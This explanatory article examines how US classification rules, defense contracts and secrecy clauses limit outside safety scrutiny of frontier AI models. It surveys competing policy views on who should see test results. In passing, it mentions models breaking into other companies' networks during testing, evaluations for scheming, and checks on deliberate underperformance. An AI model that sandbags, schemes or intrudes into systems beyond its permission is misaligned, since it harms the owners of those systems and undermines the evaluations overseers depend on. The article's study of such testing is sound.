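# National Security Secrecy and Outside Safety Scrutiny of Frontier AI Models

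## Defense ties, secrecy rules and the outside checks on frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Four of the few companies that build them (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) signed contracts with the US Department of Defense in 2025. Defense and intelligence work is subject to secrecy rules, under which the government decides who may learn a fact and can punish people who pass it on. By contrast, when testing groups, academics, regulators and reporters look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in a model, much of the value of their work comes from publishing it, because other people can then repeat the test or dispute it. Secrecy rules and outside checks now apply to the same companies, and sometimes to the same test result. People disagree about which outsiders should be able to see what developers and the government know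 about a frontier model, and how much of it they should see.

### What a developer knows

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that it would be "a big deal" if developers had given the government their weights, because officials could then do far more than with ordinary access. Anthropic told the outlet that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not respond.

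An ordinary user sees a model's answers to their requests. The developer also knows what data and methods went into training, how the model scored on tests before release, which tricks get past its safeguards, what has gone wrong in use, and how its own staff use undisclosed models.

This gap matters because a released model's safeguards make it refuse many harmful requests, and outsiders can't tell from a refusal whether it could have answered. Developers can find out by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they train to answer anything. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave a panel of biology experts access to such a version. The experts tried their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help a novice. They could not have run these tests on the public product.

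The public mostly learns of incidents when a company chooses to report them or a law requires it to. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited a recent case in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing.

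### Classification, clearances and secure rooms

Everything so far is ordinary business confidentiality, which a company can waive whenever it likes. Classified information is different. It is information that the US government has formally marked secret because disclosure could damage national security, and a company that holds it has no power to release it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out three levels, according to the harm that officials expect from a leak:

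- Confidential, for "damage" to national security
- Secret, for "serious damage"
- Top Secret, for "exceptionally grave damage"

The order also limits what information officials may classify. The first condition is that the government owns the information, controls it or produced it, or that someone else produced it for the government.

Before seeing classified material, a person needs a security clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Under the order, need to know means that the executive branch has decided the person requires the specific information to carry out, or help with, a lawful government function. This requirement can be hard for outside safety researchers to meet. Even with a Top Secret clearance and excellent reasons for wanting a test result, a researcher meets it only if an agency treats the research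 as part of its own work. The order lets agencies waive need to know for historical researchers and some former senior officials, but it has no similar waiver for people who study the safety of a technology.

A company needs a facility clearance before any employee may see classified material on the job. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for one itself and must be sponsored by a government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The company must need the access for a genuine government requirement, exist under US law, be located in US territory and keep foreign ownership or influence at a level officials accept. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances. Storing classified material on site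 requires a separate approval. A small testing nonprofit therefore cannot qualify unless an agency or a cleared company, such as a developer, sponsors it.

The most sensitive intelligence material stays inside a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which NIST's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)* defines as a space that meets the Director of National Intelligence's security standards. It can be a single room or a whole building. Classified computing runs on separate networks. WBDG's *Secure Facilities and Spaces* (2016), a set of training slides, lists SIPRNET for Secret material and JWICS for Top Secret compartmented material. For newer systems the Pentagon uses "Impact Levels", and levels 6 and 7 are classified, according to the German broadcaster DW. Nobody may take classified material off official premises without authorization, so an evaluator who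 tests a model there has to leave behind any notes and logs that contain it.

Controlled unclassified information sits below all of this. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* officially defines it as information that is not classified, but whose handling or release is restricted by a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The rules bind federal agencies and the outside organizations that handle such information for them. A reader needs no clearance, but the holder still cannot simply post it online, a restriction that is easy to miss because "unclassified" can be misread as "public".

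### Contracts and testing agreements, 2025–2026

The Pentagon's first large purchase of frontier AI began with an award to OpenAI in June 2025, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported three more awards a month later. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced all four together, each with a ceiling of $200 million, or $800 million in all (CDAO, 2025). The department pays only as it orders work, and a defense official would not tell DefenseScoop whether it had ordered any. The same official gave no clear answer on whether anyone had vetted the four models before the awards, and said only that the department would assess risks "as part of" the prototyping. Classification played no part in that exchange, which shows that an office can withhold information from outsiders simply by declining to answer.

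The contracts were not public until The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. It received more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out. According to the legible parts, the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and on the risks they foresee in the next generation. The Pentagon could in turn give them test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A developer's knowledge of its own model and the government's knowledge of its adversaries thus begin to mix in the same meetings, some of them classified.

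Developers were also adapting models to classified work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. The models are available only to people who work in classified environments, and they "refuse less" when a user gives them classified material. Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models who said they can run in top secret settings. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety tests as its other models. That may well be right, but an outsider who tests the public Claude is testing a different model, which differs at least in how often it refuses to work with classified material.

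The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down early in 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A federal judge in California overturned one designation in August, and the other was still before the appeals court in Washington, D.C., in September. That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other companies' models. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the Pentagon had already announced agreements on May 1 with eight companies to run AI on its classified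 networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle.

Four days later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models rather than use them. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms, according to a spokesperson in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations to date, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason that helpful-only models are useful. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

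Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* traced the White House's new interest in vetting models to systems that find security flaws very quickly, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had held back from public use. Executive Order 14409 followed in June and provided for classified federal testing of models whose hacking ability crosses a secret threshold.

### The outside checkers

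"Outside" here means outside the developer. Some of these checkers belong to the government, and they can see things that the others cannot.

Private evaluators work closest to the companies. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from its users or makers. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and Irregular tests their hacking ability. These groups exist to check a developer's claims with methods the developer did not choose. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, some without safeguards, and let several of the testers read the model's reasoning, which might show whether it was deliberately underperforming on a test.

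In exchange, the testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the sample terms it has released, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. These terms restrict testers before any question of classification arises, but OpenAI can lift the restriction and has done so. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports on its models after review.

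Academics mostly work with publicly available models, including those whose weights the developer has published. This limits what they can see, but it also leaves them with fewer obligations. One of OpenAI's sample agreements lets researchers publish noncommercial results from generally available versions without approval. Academics also develop many of the methods that other evaluators use, and they are the most likely to point out that a popular test measures the wrong thing.

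Government testers can bring highly sensitive information into a test, which neither group can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that testers often need such information, about methods of attack and the people who might use them, to work out how a model could contribute to real harm. The institute also thought the science too young for any outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. It saw independent testing as a way to verify companies' claims, give developers a fuller picture of their own models, advance the methods and keep governments informed. Secrecy helps most with keeping governments informed, because a government can prepare for a danger without disclosing it. Testing methods improve faster when many people can criticize them.

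State regulators have legal authority that private testers lack. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Regulators depend heavily on what developers disclose in those filings.

Journalists check the government as well as the companies, and the Intercept lawsuit is a fair example of what they can obtain. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that another document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this draft clause. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told the reporters hours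 later to disregard the confirmation. The released pages don't settle whether the signed contract included the clause, though OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon backs it. The public relies on what journalists and other outside checkers manage to publish when deciding which products to trust and what to ask of lawmakers.

### When a test result becomes secret

Suppose that CAISI tests an unreleased model in a classified facility, with its safeguards removed, and finds that the model can break into the control systems of city water utilities. An official with the authority to do so marks the result Secret. There may be a good reason: the details would help an attacker. Officials who work on the problem can read the report, and so can the developer's cleared employees whose help the government needs. Without further permission from the government, the following people can no longer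 learn of the finding:

- most of the developer's own staff, including safety researchers who lack a clearance or a need to know
- METR, Apollo Research and other private evaluators, who cannot check the result or look for the same ability in the next model
- academics, who cannot tell whether the test was any good
- UK AISI, unless Washington decides to share the result with London
- California's regulators, because state officials must meet the same three conditions for access as everyone else
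- rival developers, whose models may have the same ability
- journalists, whose FOIA request will bring a refusal or a blacked-out page
- the public, including the staff of any water utility where nobody holds a clearance

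## Three views on who should see inside a frontier model

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether a finding like the one about water utilities should be kept from so many people. Some would keep it restricted, because anyone who learns how the model broke in can try the same thing. Others would announce what the model can do and how officials judged the danger, and withhold only the steps an attacker could copy. A middle group would let vetted reviewers see everything and tell the public as much of their verdict as is safe.

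Most of this argument has been about Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defense of military networks, decides whether a model crosses the secret hacking threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model". The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organizations that developers and officials pick to receive it early.

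The tests are classified, and officials also kept the framework private, though nothing in the order classifies it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details, which left other companies, policymakers, researchers and allied governments without that information. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

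### Keeping the details inside a cleared circle

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that the agency wants access to every commercial model. What has changed, he said, "is what these models can actually do". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that NSA staff were using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and studying how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This work might call for secrecy, because a public report on it would show four rival governments what to repair and could show everyone else where American networks are exposed.

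Officials have explained the secrecy itself only briefly. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), one official said the government was not going to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a critic of the order, gave the clearest short reason for classifying the tests. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she granted that a secret test stops adversaries from working out which exploits (ways of taking advantage of a software flaw) the government can and can't detect.

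Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller case for secrecy in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race he expected with China to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* he began with the theft of weights, which would give a rival what the developer had spent years and a fortune to produce. In the short run he worried even more about the theft of "algorithmic secrets", the technical ideas behind the next generation of models. He estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. They are also harder to guard than weights, because employees can remember them and take them to a new job.

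Aschenbrenner did not believe that companies could hold off a determined state on their own, because only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on what the NSA knows about state hackers. He therefore wanted researchers to hold clearances, work in SCIFs and see only what their own job required. He thought this was feasible because probably only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that hardware is a risk too, since a government project that bought its parts from today's suppliers could end up with Chinese sabotage tools deep inside its data centers.

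He presented all this as a safety measure too. A thief can run a stolen model without any of the developer's safeguards. A country that is a year or two ahead of its rivals can also pause for six months when a new model behaves strangely, while a country that is a month or two ahead probably can't. I think this part of his case should most trouble people who favor openness on safety grounds, because if he is right, leaks reduce the time available for careful testing.

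Aschenbrenner's precedent was nuclear physics. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish new measurements showing that graphite could sustain a chain reaction, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. The next year, in Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly. He had no published figure to check his own against, and the German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The story supports his point about rivals, but it also shows that errors can survive when results go unpublished. An American tester who makes a mistake in a classified report is in much the same position unless a cleared colleague catches it.

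Aschenbrenner did want oversight of the people in charge. In *IV. The Project* he argued that courts, the Constitution and norms such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed when first tested. He noted that Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project, thought this should not happen again, and suggested Senate confirmation for the key officials. Under this arrangement, officials look at the secrets on the public's behalf as part of their job. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent, but he thought the alternative looked worse.

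His argument covers model weights and algorithmic secrets, not everything that officials kept private in 2026. It does not cover the criteria for calling a model dangerous or most test results, so anyone who uses it to justify keeping those secret has to show that releasing them would also help a thief or an attacker. His predictions have also had mixed success. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of them, finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response he expected. These findings cast more doubt on his timetable than on his reasons for secrecy.

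### Publishing by default

The people who want the rules made public include free-market advocates who dislike regulation and others who want more of it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left and right was asking for the framework's release. Only big companies had read it, and the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

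Juan Londoño (2026) made the free-market case in an August 10 piece for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He began by arguing that an evaluation gives the public a second opinion on a developer's claim that its model is safe enough to release. Businesses that build on the model also need this opinion. If something goes wrong later, it helps them tell whether they set the model up badly or whether it had a flaw that nobody could have foreseen.

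In his view, an evaluation whose criteria, evaluators and results are hidden does none of this. Independent scholars can't check whether the testers are competent or their assumptions sound. Approval proves little, because people can suspect that a company won it through political connections, or that the evaluators ignored a serious flaw. A refusal invites the same suspicion, and Londoño thought the export controls the administration had placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had already done so. He concluded that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none.

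That conclusion depends on public trust being the main purpose of testing, which is doubtful. A test that leads a water utility to repair its control systems does some good even if the public never hears of it. Londoño's point about error is harder to answer, because a mistake that outsiders can't see is likely to last longer whatever the test is for.

Hickok focused on the smaller AI companies, academics, journalists and civil society groups that cannot see the results or know what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. She objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and leaves no way to obtain the criteria or results through FOIA. When the government judges the safety of drugs and vehicles, or issues environmental permits, it uses some combination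 of published criteria, a public comment period, and records that courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually review.

The comparison is fair for procedure but weaker for the tests themselves. A foreign intelligence service could study a published hacking test and adapt to it, while publishing a drug trial's protocol doesn't change how a tumor responds. Publishing a rule about who may appeal a decision, or a count of how many models the NSA has reviewed, doesn't carry the same risk.

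Hickok also feared that secrecy would spread. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that within days of the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) raises the worry about favoritism most sharply. The group, which has sued under FOIA to obtain the framework, wants frontier models "rigorously tested", but it objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without any law authorizing it to do so. It says this administration has already retaliated against AI companies for refusing certain uses of their technology. If the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for security reasons or as retaliation.

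Defenders of the order can point out that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but critics reply that a scheme can work like a license without being called one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted that a developer can't refuse the "covered" label even if it declines to take part in the framework. Officials may not tell the developer how they assessed its model.

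Londoño accepted that evaluation details should stay classified if they could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack, but he wanted officials to publish relatively safe information, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. A commentary in Tech Policy Press describes how this could work. Export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. Officials could likewise publish a computing or capability threshold for review and keep the attack tests classified. A computing threshold is a crude measure of hacking ability, but developers would at least know whether they face review.

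### Letting vetted reviewers in

Supporters of graded access think both sides have identified a real danger. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) connected the two worries a year before the dispute over the order. The models most worth stealing are those companies have not yet released, which the public, policymakers and auditors also can't see. Better security alone would protect these models from spies without showing whether they were safe. The commentary therefore recommended government help with security, possibly including clearances for key staff, along with mandatory disclosure to the government about internal models.

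The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group that atomic scientists founded in 1945, applied similar reasoning to the order. In its memo in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), FAS would leave the hacking tests classified. But it argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The agency might designate a model that is not especially dangerous, which would delay the developer and waste officials' effort. It might also miss a dangerous one, which would then be released without the safeguards it needed.

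FAS also made a practical argument that should matter even to officials who care little for openness. Developers can't examine the tests or see whether the NSA holds their competitors to the same standard. Because the framework is voluntary, some may decide that taking part isn't worth the trouble, and the government couldn't then test the models that worry it most.

The memo proposes that federally funded research centers, which are nonprofits that already do classified work, run the tests while the NSA keeps the final decision. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, so that access does not depend on personal connections. The proposal would do more to reduce error than to reduce public distrust, because the centers would send classified reports to their sponsoring agency. The public would know that a second group of experts had examined a model, but not what they had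 found.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, has paid more attention to the rules for access. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), Louise Marie Hurel described what scholars call securitization, in which officials present an issue as an existential threat and a small group then settles it outside ordinary politics. She agreed that frontier AI warrants some security attention and that developers have good reasons to give different people different levels of access. She asked who sets those levels, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access.

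Hurel's best example was the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models and bring in independent experts to evaluate them, under a law anyone can read. A government can therefore insist on seeing a company's model without hiding its grounds. Hurel also raised the objection that standards bodies work too slowly for this technology. She answered that governments and companies could agree now on minimum disclosures and published triggers for review, and leave formal standards for later.

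RUSI's earlier taskforce paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, covers private evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wanted to move beyond the idea that openness and security are simply opposed, so they matched each kind of access to its risks and to suitable controls. Their scheme covers companies' own secrets and would not get anyone into a classified facility. FAS and RUSI therefore address different halves of the problem, and a complete system of graded access would need both.

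### Common ground and open questions

Nobody quoted here asks developers to publish the weights of their most powerful closed models or wants attackers to have a working method. They also agree that a developer's own assurance is not enough to establish that a model is safe. Aschenbrenner doubted that companies' promises were good enough to stake American lives on, and Londoño described evaluation as a second voice, needed because the developer's is not enough. All of them want oversight of the officials, though Aschenbrenner would assign it to Congress and the courts, FAS to technical experts, and Hickok and Protect Democracy to the public as well.

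What remains in dispute comes down largely to six questions:

- How far does legal secrecy reach? If the government can classify only what it owns, controls or produces, much of what a developer learns about its own model may remain free to share. If contracts and joint testing bring that knowledge under government control, the openness camp has more to fear.
- What does secrecy protect, and how well? Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China had already fully penetrated the American AI companies. If that is even partly right, keeping facts from American researchers buys little until the companies' security improves. Weights, attack methods and review criteria may also need quite different answers.
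- What do outside reviewers add? The case for taking risks to let them in depends on their finding things that developers and officials miss, and on how much access they need to do so.
- Can federal testing replace them? Experts from other agencies already give CAISI regular feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, as NIST describes. If government testers are skilled, well informed and willing to contradict a developer that the Pentagon depends on, the loss of outside testing matters less.
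- Do state laws still bite? A secrecy exception that covered only attack details would leave most of the disclosures under California's SB 53 intact, but a broad one could empty the filings of the facts that regulators most need.
- Can cleared reviewers stand in for the public? They can look at the evidence, but an agency decides what they may reveal. Whether their judgment deserves trust depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can tell anyone when the agency ignores their advice.

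## Which model information the law can make secret

The developer in the water utility example might have found the same ability a month before CAISI did. Under the rules that govern most classified information, the developer's freedom to publish depends on where the finding came from, regardless of how dangerous it is. CAISI's report belongs to the government, so an official can mark it Secret. An official usually cannot classify the developer's earlier result, because it came from the company's own staff and computers. However, a few laws restrict private information, and a company can accept further restrictions by contract.

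### What an official needs in order to classify

Section 1.1 of the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions, and information must meet all of them:

- An official with written authority to classify makes the decision.
- The information meets the condition already described: government ownership or control, or production by or for the government.
- The information concerns one of the eight subjects in section 1.4.
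- The official has reason to expect that a leak would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The list of subjects does little to protect a developer. It includes "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of infrastructure. CAISI's finding about water utilities easily fits the list, and the damage from a leak isn't hard to describe. Whether information about a privately trained model can be made secret therefore depends almost entirely on the second condition.

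If a company trains a model with its own money, staff and data, the government doesn't own the model, and the model wasn't produced by or for the government. The model could then be classified only if it is under the government's control, and the order never defines "control". An aggressive official might argue that the power to restrict a model's export amounts to control. The order's definition of "records" suggests a narrower meaning. It includes papers that a contractor, licensee or grant holder keeps, if an agency controls them under the terms of the contract, license or grant. On that reading, control comes from a specific agreement, so the government doesn't control the model of a developer that has signed none. But because the definition mentions licenses, a future law requiring developers to get a federal license might give an agency that control.

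The industrial security rules, which bind companies that hold classified material, are stricter on this point. Under *§ 117.13 Classification* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, officials can classify information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. The information must also meet the test of government ownership, production or control. So even if an official stretched "control" to cover a commercial model, the developer could answer that nothing classified went into it.

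NASA's regulations contain much the same limit. *Proprietary information*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the relevant section, covers company proposals that NASA turns down but would want to classify if the government had jurisdiction. NASA should then tell the company why the material needs safeguarding. The rule provides for advice and does not mention an order.

If a contractor's staff believe that information they originated should be classified, they must protect it as though it already were and send it to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide under the executive order. A cautious security officer could therefore delay a safety finding for a month, even if the agency then concludes that it has no power to classify it.

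### When an agency pays, tests or fine-tunes

Government money can affect whether information about a model can be classified, depending on what the money buys. An agency that subscribes to an existing commercial model is paying for a service, and the developer would have built the model anyway. But if the agency commissions a new model or hires an evaluator to study one, the developer or evaluator is producing information for the government. An official may then classify the results if they concern a listed subject and a leak would do harm that the official can describe.

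When an agency tests a model, its report is a government product. The weights the developer lent for the test, and whatever it already knew about them, remain the developer's. But a classified briefing from the agency can restrict what the developer writes afterward. Contractor staff who "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information must carry its markings over to whatever they write, which is called derivative classification. If the agency tells the developer that its model can defeat a particular type of pump controller, a new internal study that starts from this tip is probably classified, but one the company finished the previous week isn't, even if it found the same thing. A developer that wants to publish its own findings therefore has good reason to finish and date its tests before anyone attends the briefing.

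If the secret leaks, the industrial security rules require employees who attended the briefing to keep protecting it, even after it appears in a newspaper. Colleagues who missed the briefing can discuss the same news story freely.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. If an agency commissions the work, the developer is producing the new version for the government even when all the examples are public, and an official may classify it if the other conditions are met. If the examples are classified, the new weights incorporate classified information, and the developer's staff must treat them as classified from the start. The order directs classifiers to put the secret part of a document in a separate addendum whenever practicable. This is easy for a report with one sensitive page, but nobody can reliably remove a secret from a set of weights because training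 spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers. Officials will therefore almost certainly classify the whole file.

Running a commercial model on a classified network has no such effect. The prompts, answers and logs may be classified, but ordinary use doesn't alter the weights, and the company's own copy doesn't change.

An official can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the order's criteria for classification. For example, one model's score on one hacking exercise might be harmless, but a government table of every model's score on every exercise would show an attacker which model to buy.

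### The order's limits and who can invoke them

Section 1.7 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. An agency therefore can't lawfully classify a test report to hide its own mistakes in running the test. The section also forbids classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security.

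But the ban depends on the official's purpose. If the same report describes a working attack on a water utility, the official has a legitimate reason to classify it, and doing so may also hide the mistake. The order requires officials to mark which portions are classified, so an account of the mistake should stay unclassified if they can separate it from the rest. Outsiders have few ways to check whether officials have done this.

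Outsiders also cannot sue to enforce these limits, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court, although a FOIA suit can bring the question before a judge indirectly. People who lawfully hold the information may challenge its classification inside the agency and then appeal to an interagency panel. A contractor that hears nothing from the agency for 120 days can go to the panel, but it must keep protecting the information in the meantime.

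Anyone else can ask for a declassification review, but they have to describe the document well enough for officials to find it, which is difficult when the agency may refuse to confirm that it exists. Intelligence agencies, including the NSA, don't have to act on review requests from organizations, or from people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. An academic in London who holds only a British passport couldn't demand a review from the NSA, and METR couldn't demand one in its own name.

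Classification under the order lasts ten years by default, and officials can choose a period of up to 25 years, with exceptions for matters such as human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Agencies can keep some records classified for longer, including those that would reveal current weaknesses in infrastructure. A finding that an official marks Secret in 2026 would normally be declassified in 2036, long after the developer has retired the model.

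The order's penalties range from reprimand to loss of access and apply to federal staff, contractors, licensees and grant holders. Criminal laws such as the Espionage Act cover more people, including some who have never held a clearance.

### What a defense contract adds

A classified contract comes with a security classification specification, usually on DD Form 254, which must identify which parts of the work are classified. If the specification lists only the training data for a military version and its scores on military tasks, classification does not prevent the developer's staff from discussing the rest of their work. The contracting agency alone decides what the specification covers, though it may ask the contractor for advice.

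When the work is finished, the contractor must return the government's material. It may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects, and the specification stays in force for that time. Information can stay classified after the contract ends. Even when the declassification date printed on a document has passed, the contractor must ask the agency before treating the document as declassified, and declassification isn't permission to publish.

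Much of what a contractor knows is unclassified, but the Pentagon can restrict its release through clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). A contractor that accepts the clause may not give anyone outside its organization "any unclassified information" about any part of the contract or any related program. The clause exempts information that was already public, information that the contracting officer has approved in writing for release, and the results of fundamental research that involves no sensitive defense information.

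In July 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) restated when officers should use the clause. Its *Class Deviation* (2026) requires them to include it whenever a company doing the work will receive or produce unclassified material that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". Work on a frontier model for the military would usually involve such material.

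According to FindLaw's *Disclosure of information*, a contractor that wants to publish must apply at least ten business days ahead and explain what it wants to release, through what medium and why. It must also put a similar restriction into its subcontracts, so an evaluator that a developer hires to work on the contract is restricted too. An evaluator outside the contract can't get the information without the officer's approval. The clause has no end date and sets no standard for the officer's decision, so the officer could refuse to release a safety report for much weaker reasons than would be enough under Executive Order 13526.

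It is unclear how much "pertaining to" covers. Test results on a version built for the military plainly pertain to the contract, while a safety report on the commercial model, written for the public and the developer's other customers, has a separate purpose. But engineers adapting the model for the Pentagon might discover a technique that defeats its safeguards. Although the flaw would affect every customer, the company learned of it while working on the contract, so a cautious lawyer would tell the company to ask permission before disclosing the flaw.

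Some defense deals leave the clause out. The Pentagon made its 2025 award to OpenAI as an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement that the standard procurement clauses don't automatically govern. Such a restriction then binds the developer only if the two sides write it into the agreement. The blacked-out pages that The Intercept received matter partly because they could contain one.

The rules on controlled unclassified information apply to categories of information, regardless of what the contract says about publication. Under the Department of War's definition, they cover only information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. The definition may include test results that a developer prepares for an agency, but it excludes those the developer produces for itself.

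The defense version, "covered defense information", includes controlled technical information with a military or space application. The Pentagon's examples of technical information include data sets, studies, source code and executable code. Contractors must secure the computers that hold covered defense information and report any hack within 72 hours. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products don't include these requirements, so a developer takes on fewer obligations by selling the Pentagon its public model than by adapting one for it. The controls on this information last until an agency lifts them, with no default ten-year limit like the one for classified documents.

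### Nuclear secrets in private hands

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the main exception to the principle that the government classifies only its own information. eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or on the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category. The definition has no exception for data that people worked out themselves, and such information is often called "born secret".

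Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, applied this idea to language models. They argued that a model's explanation of how to build a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. If it publishes weights from which anyone can extract the design, the weights might be secret too. Communicating Restricted Data is a crime if the person doing it intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

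The main precedent dates from 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal judge, with some apprehension, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. The government dropped the case that September after other people had published similar information, and the article appeared in November. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

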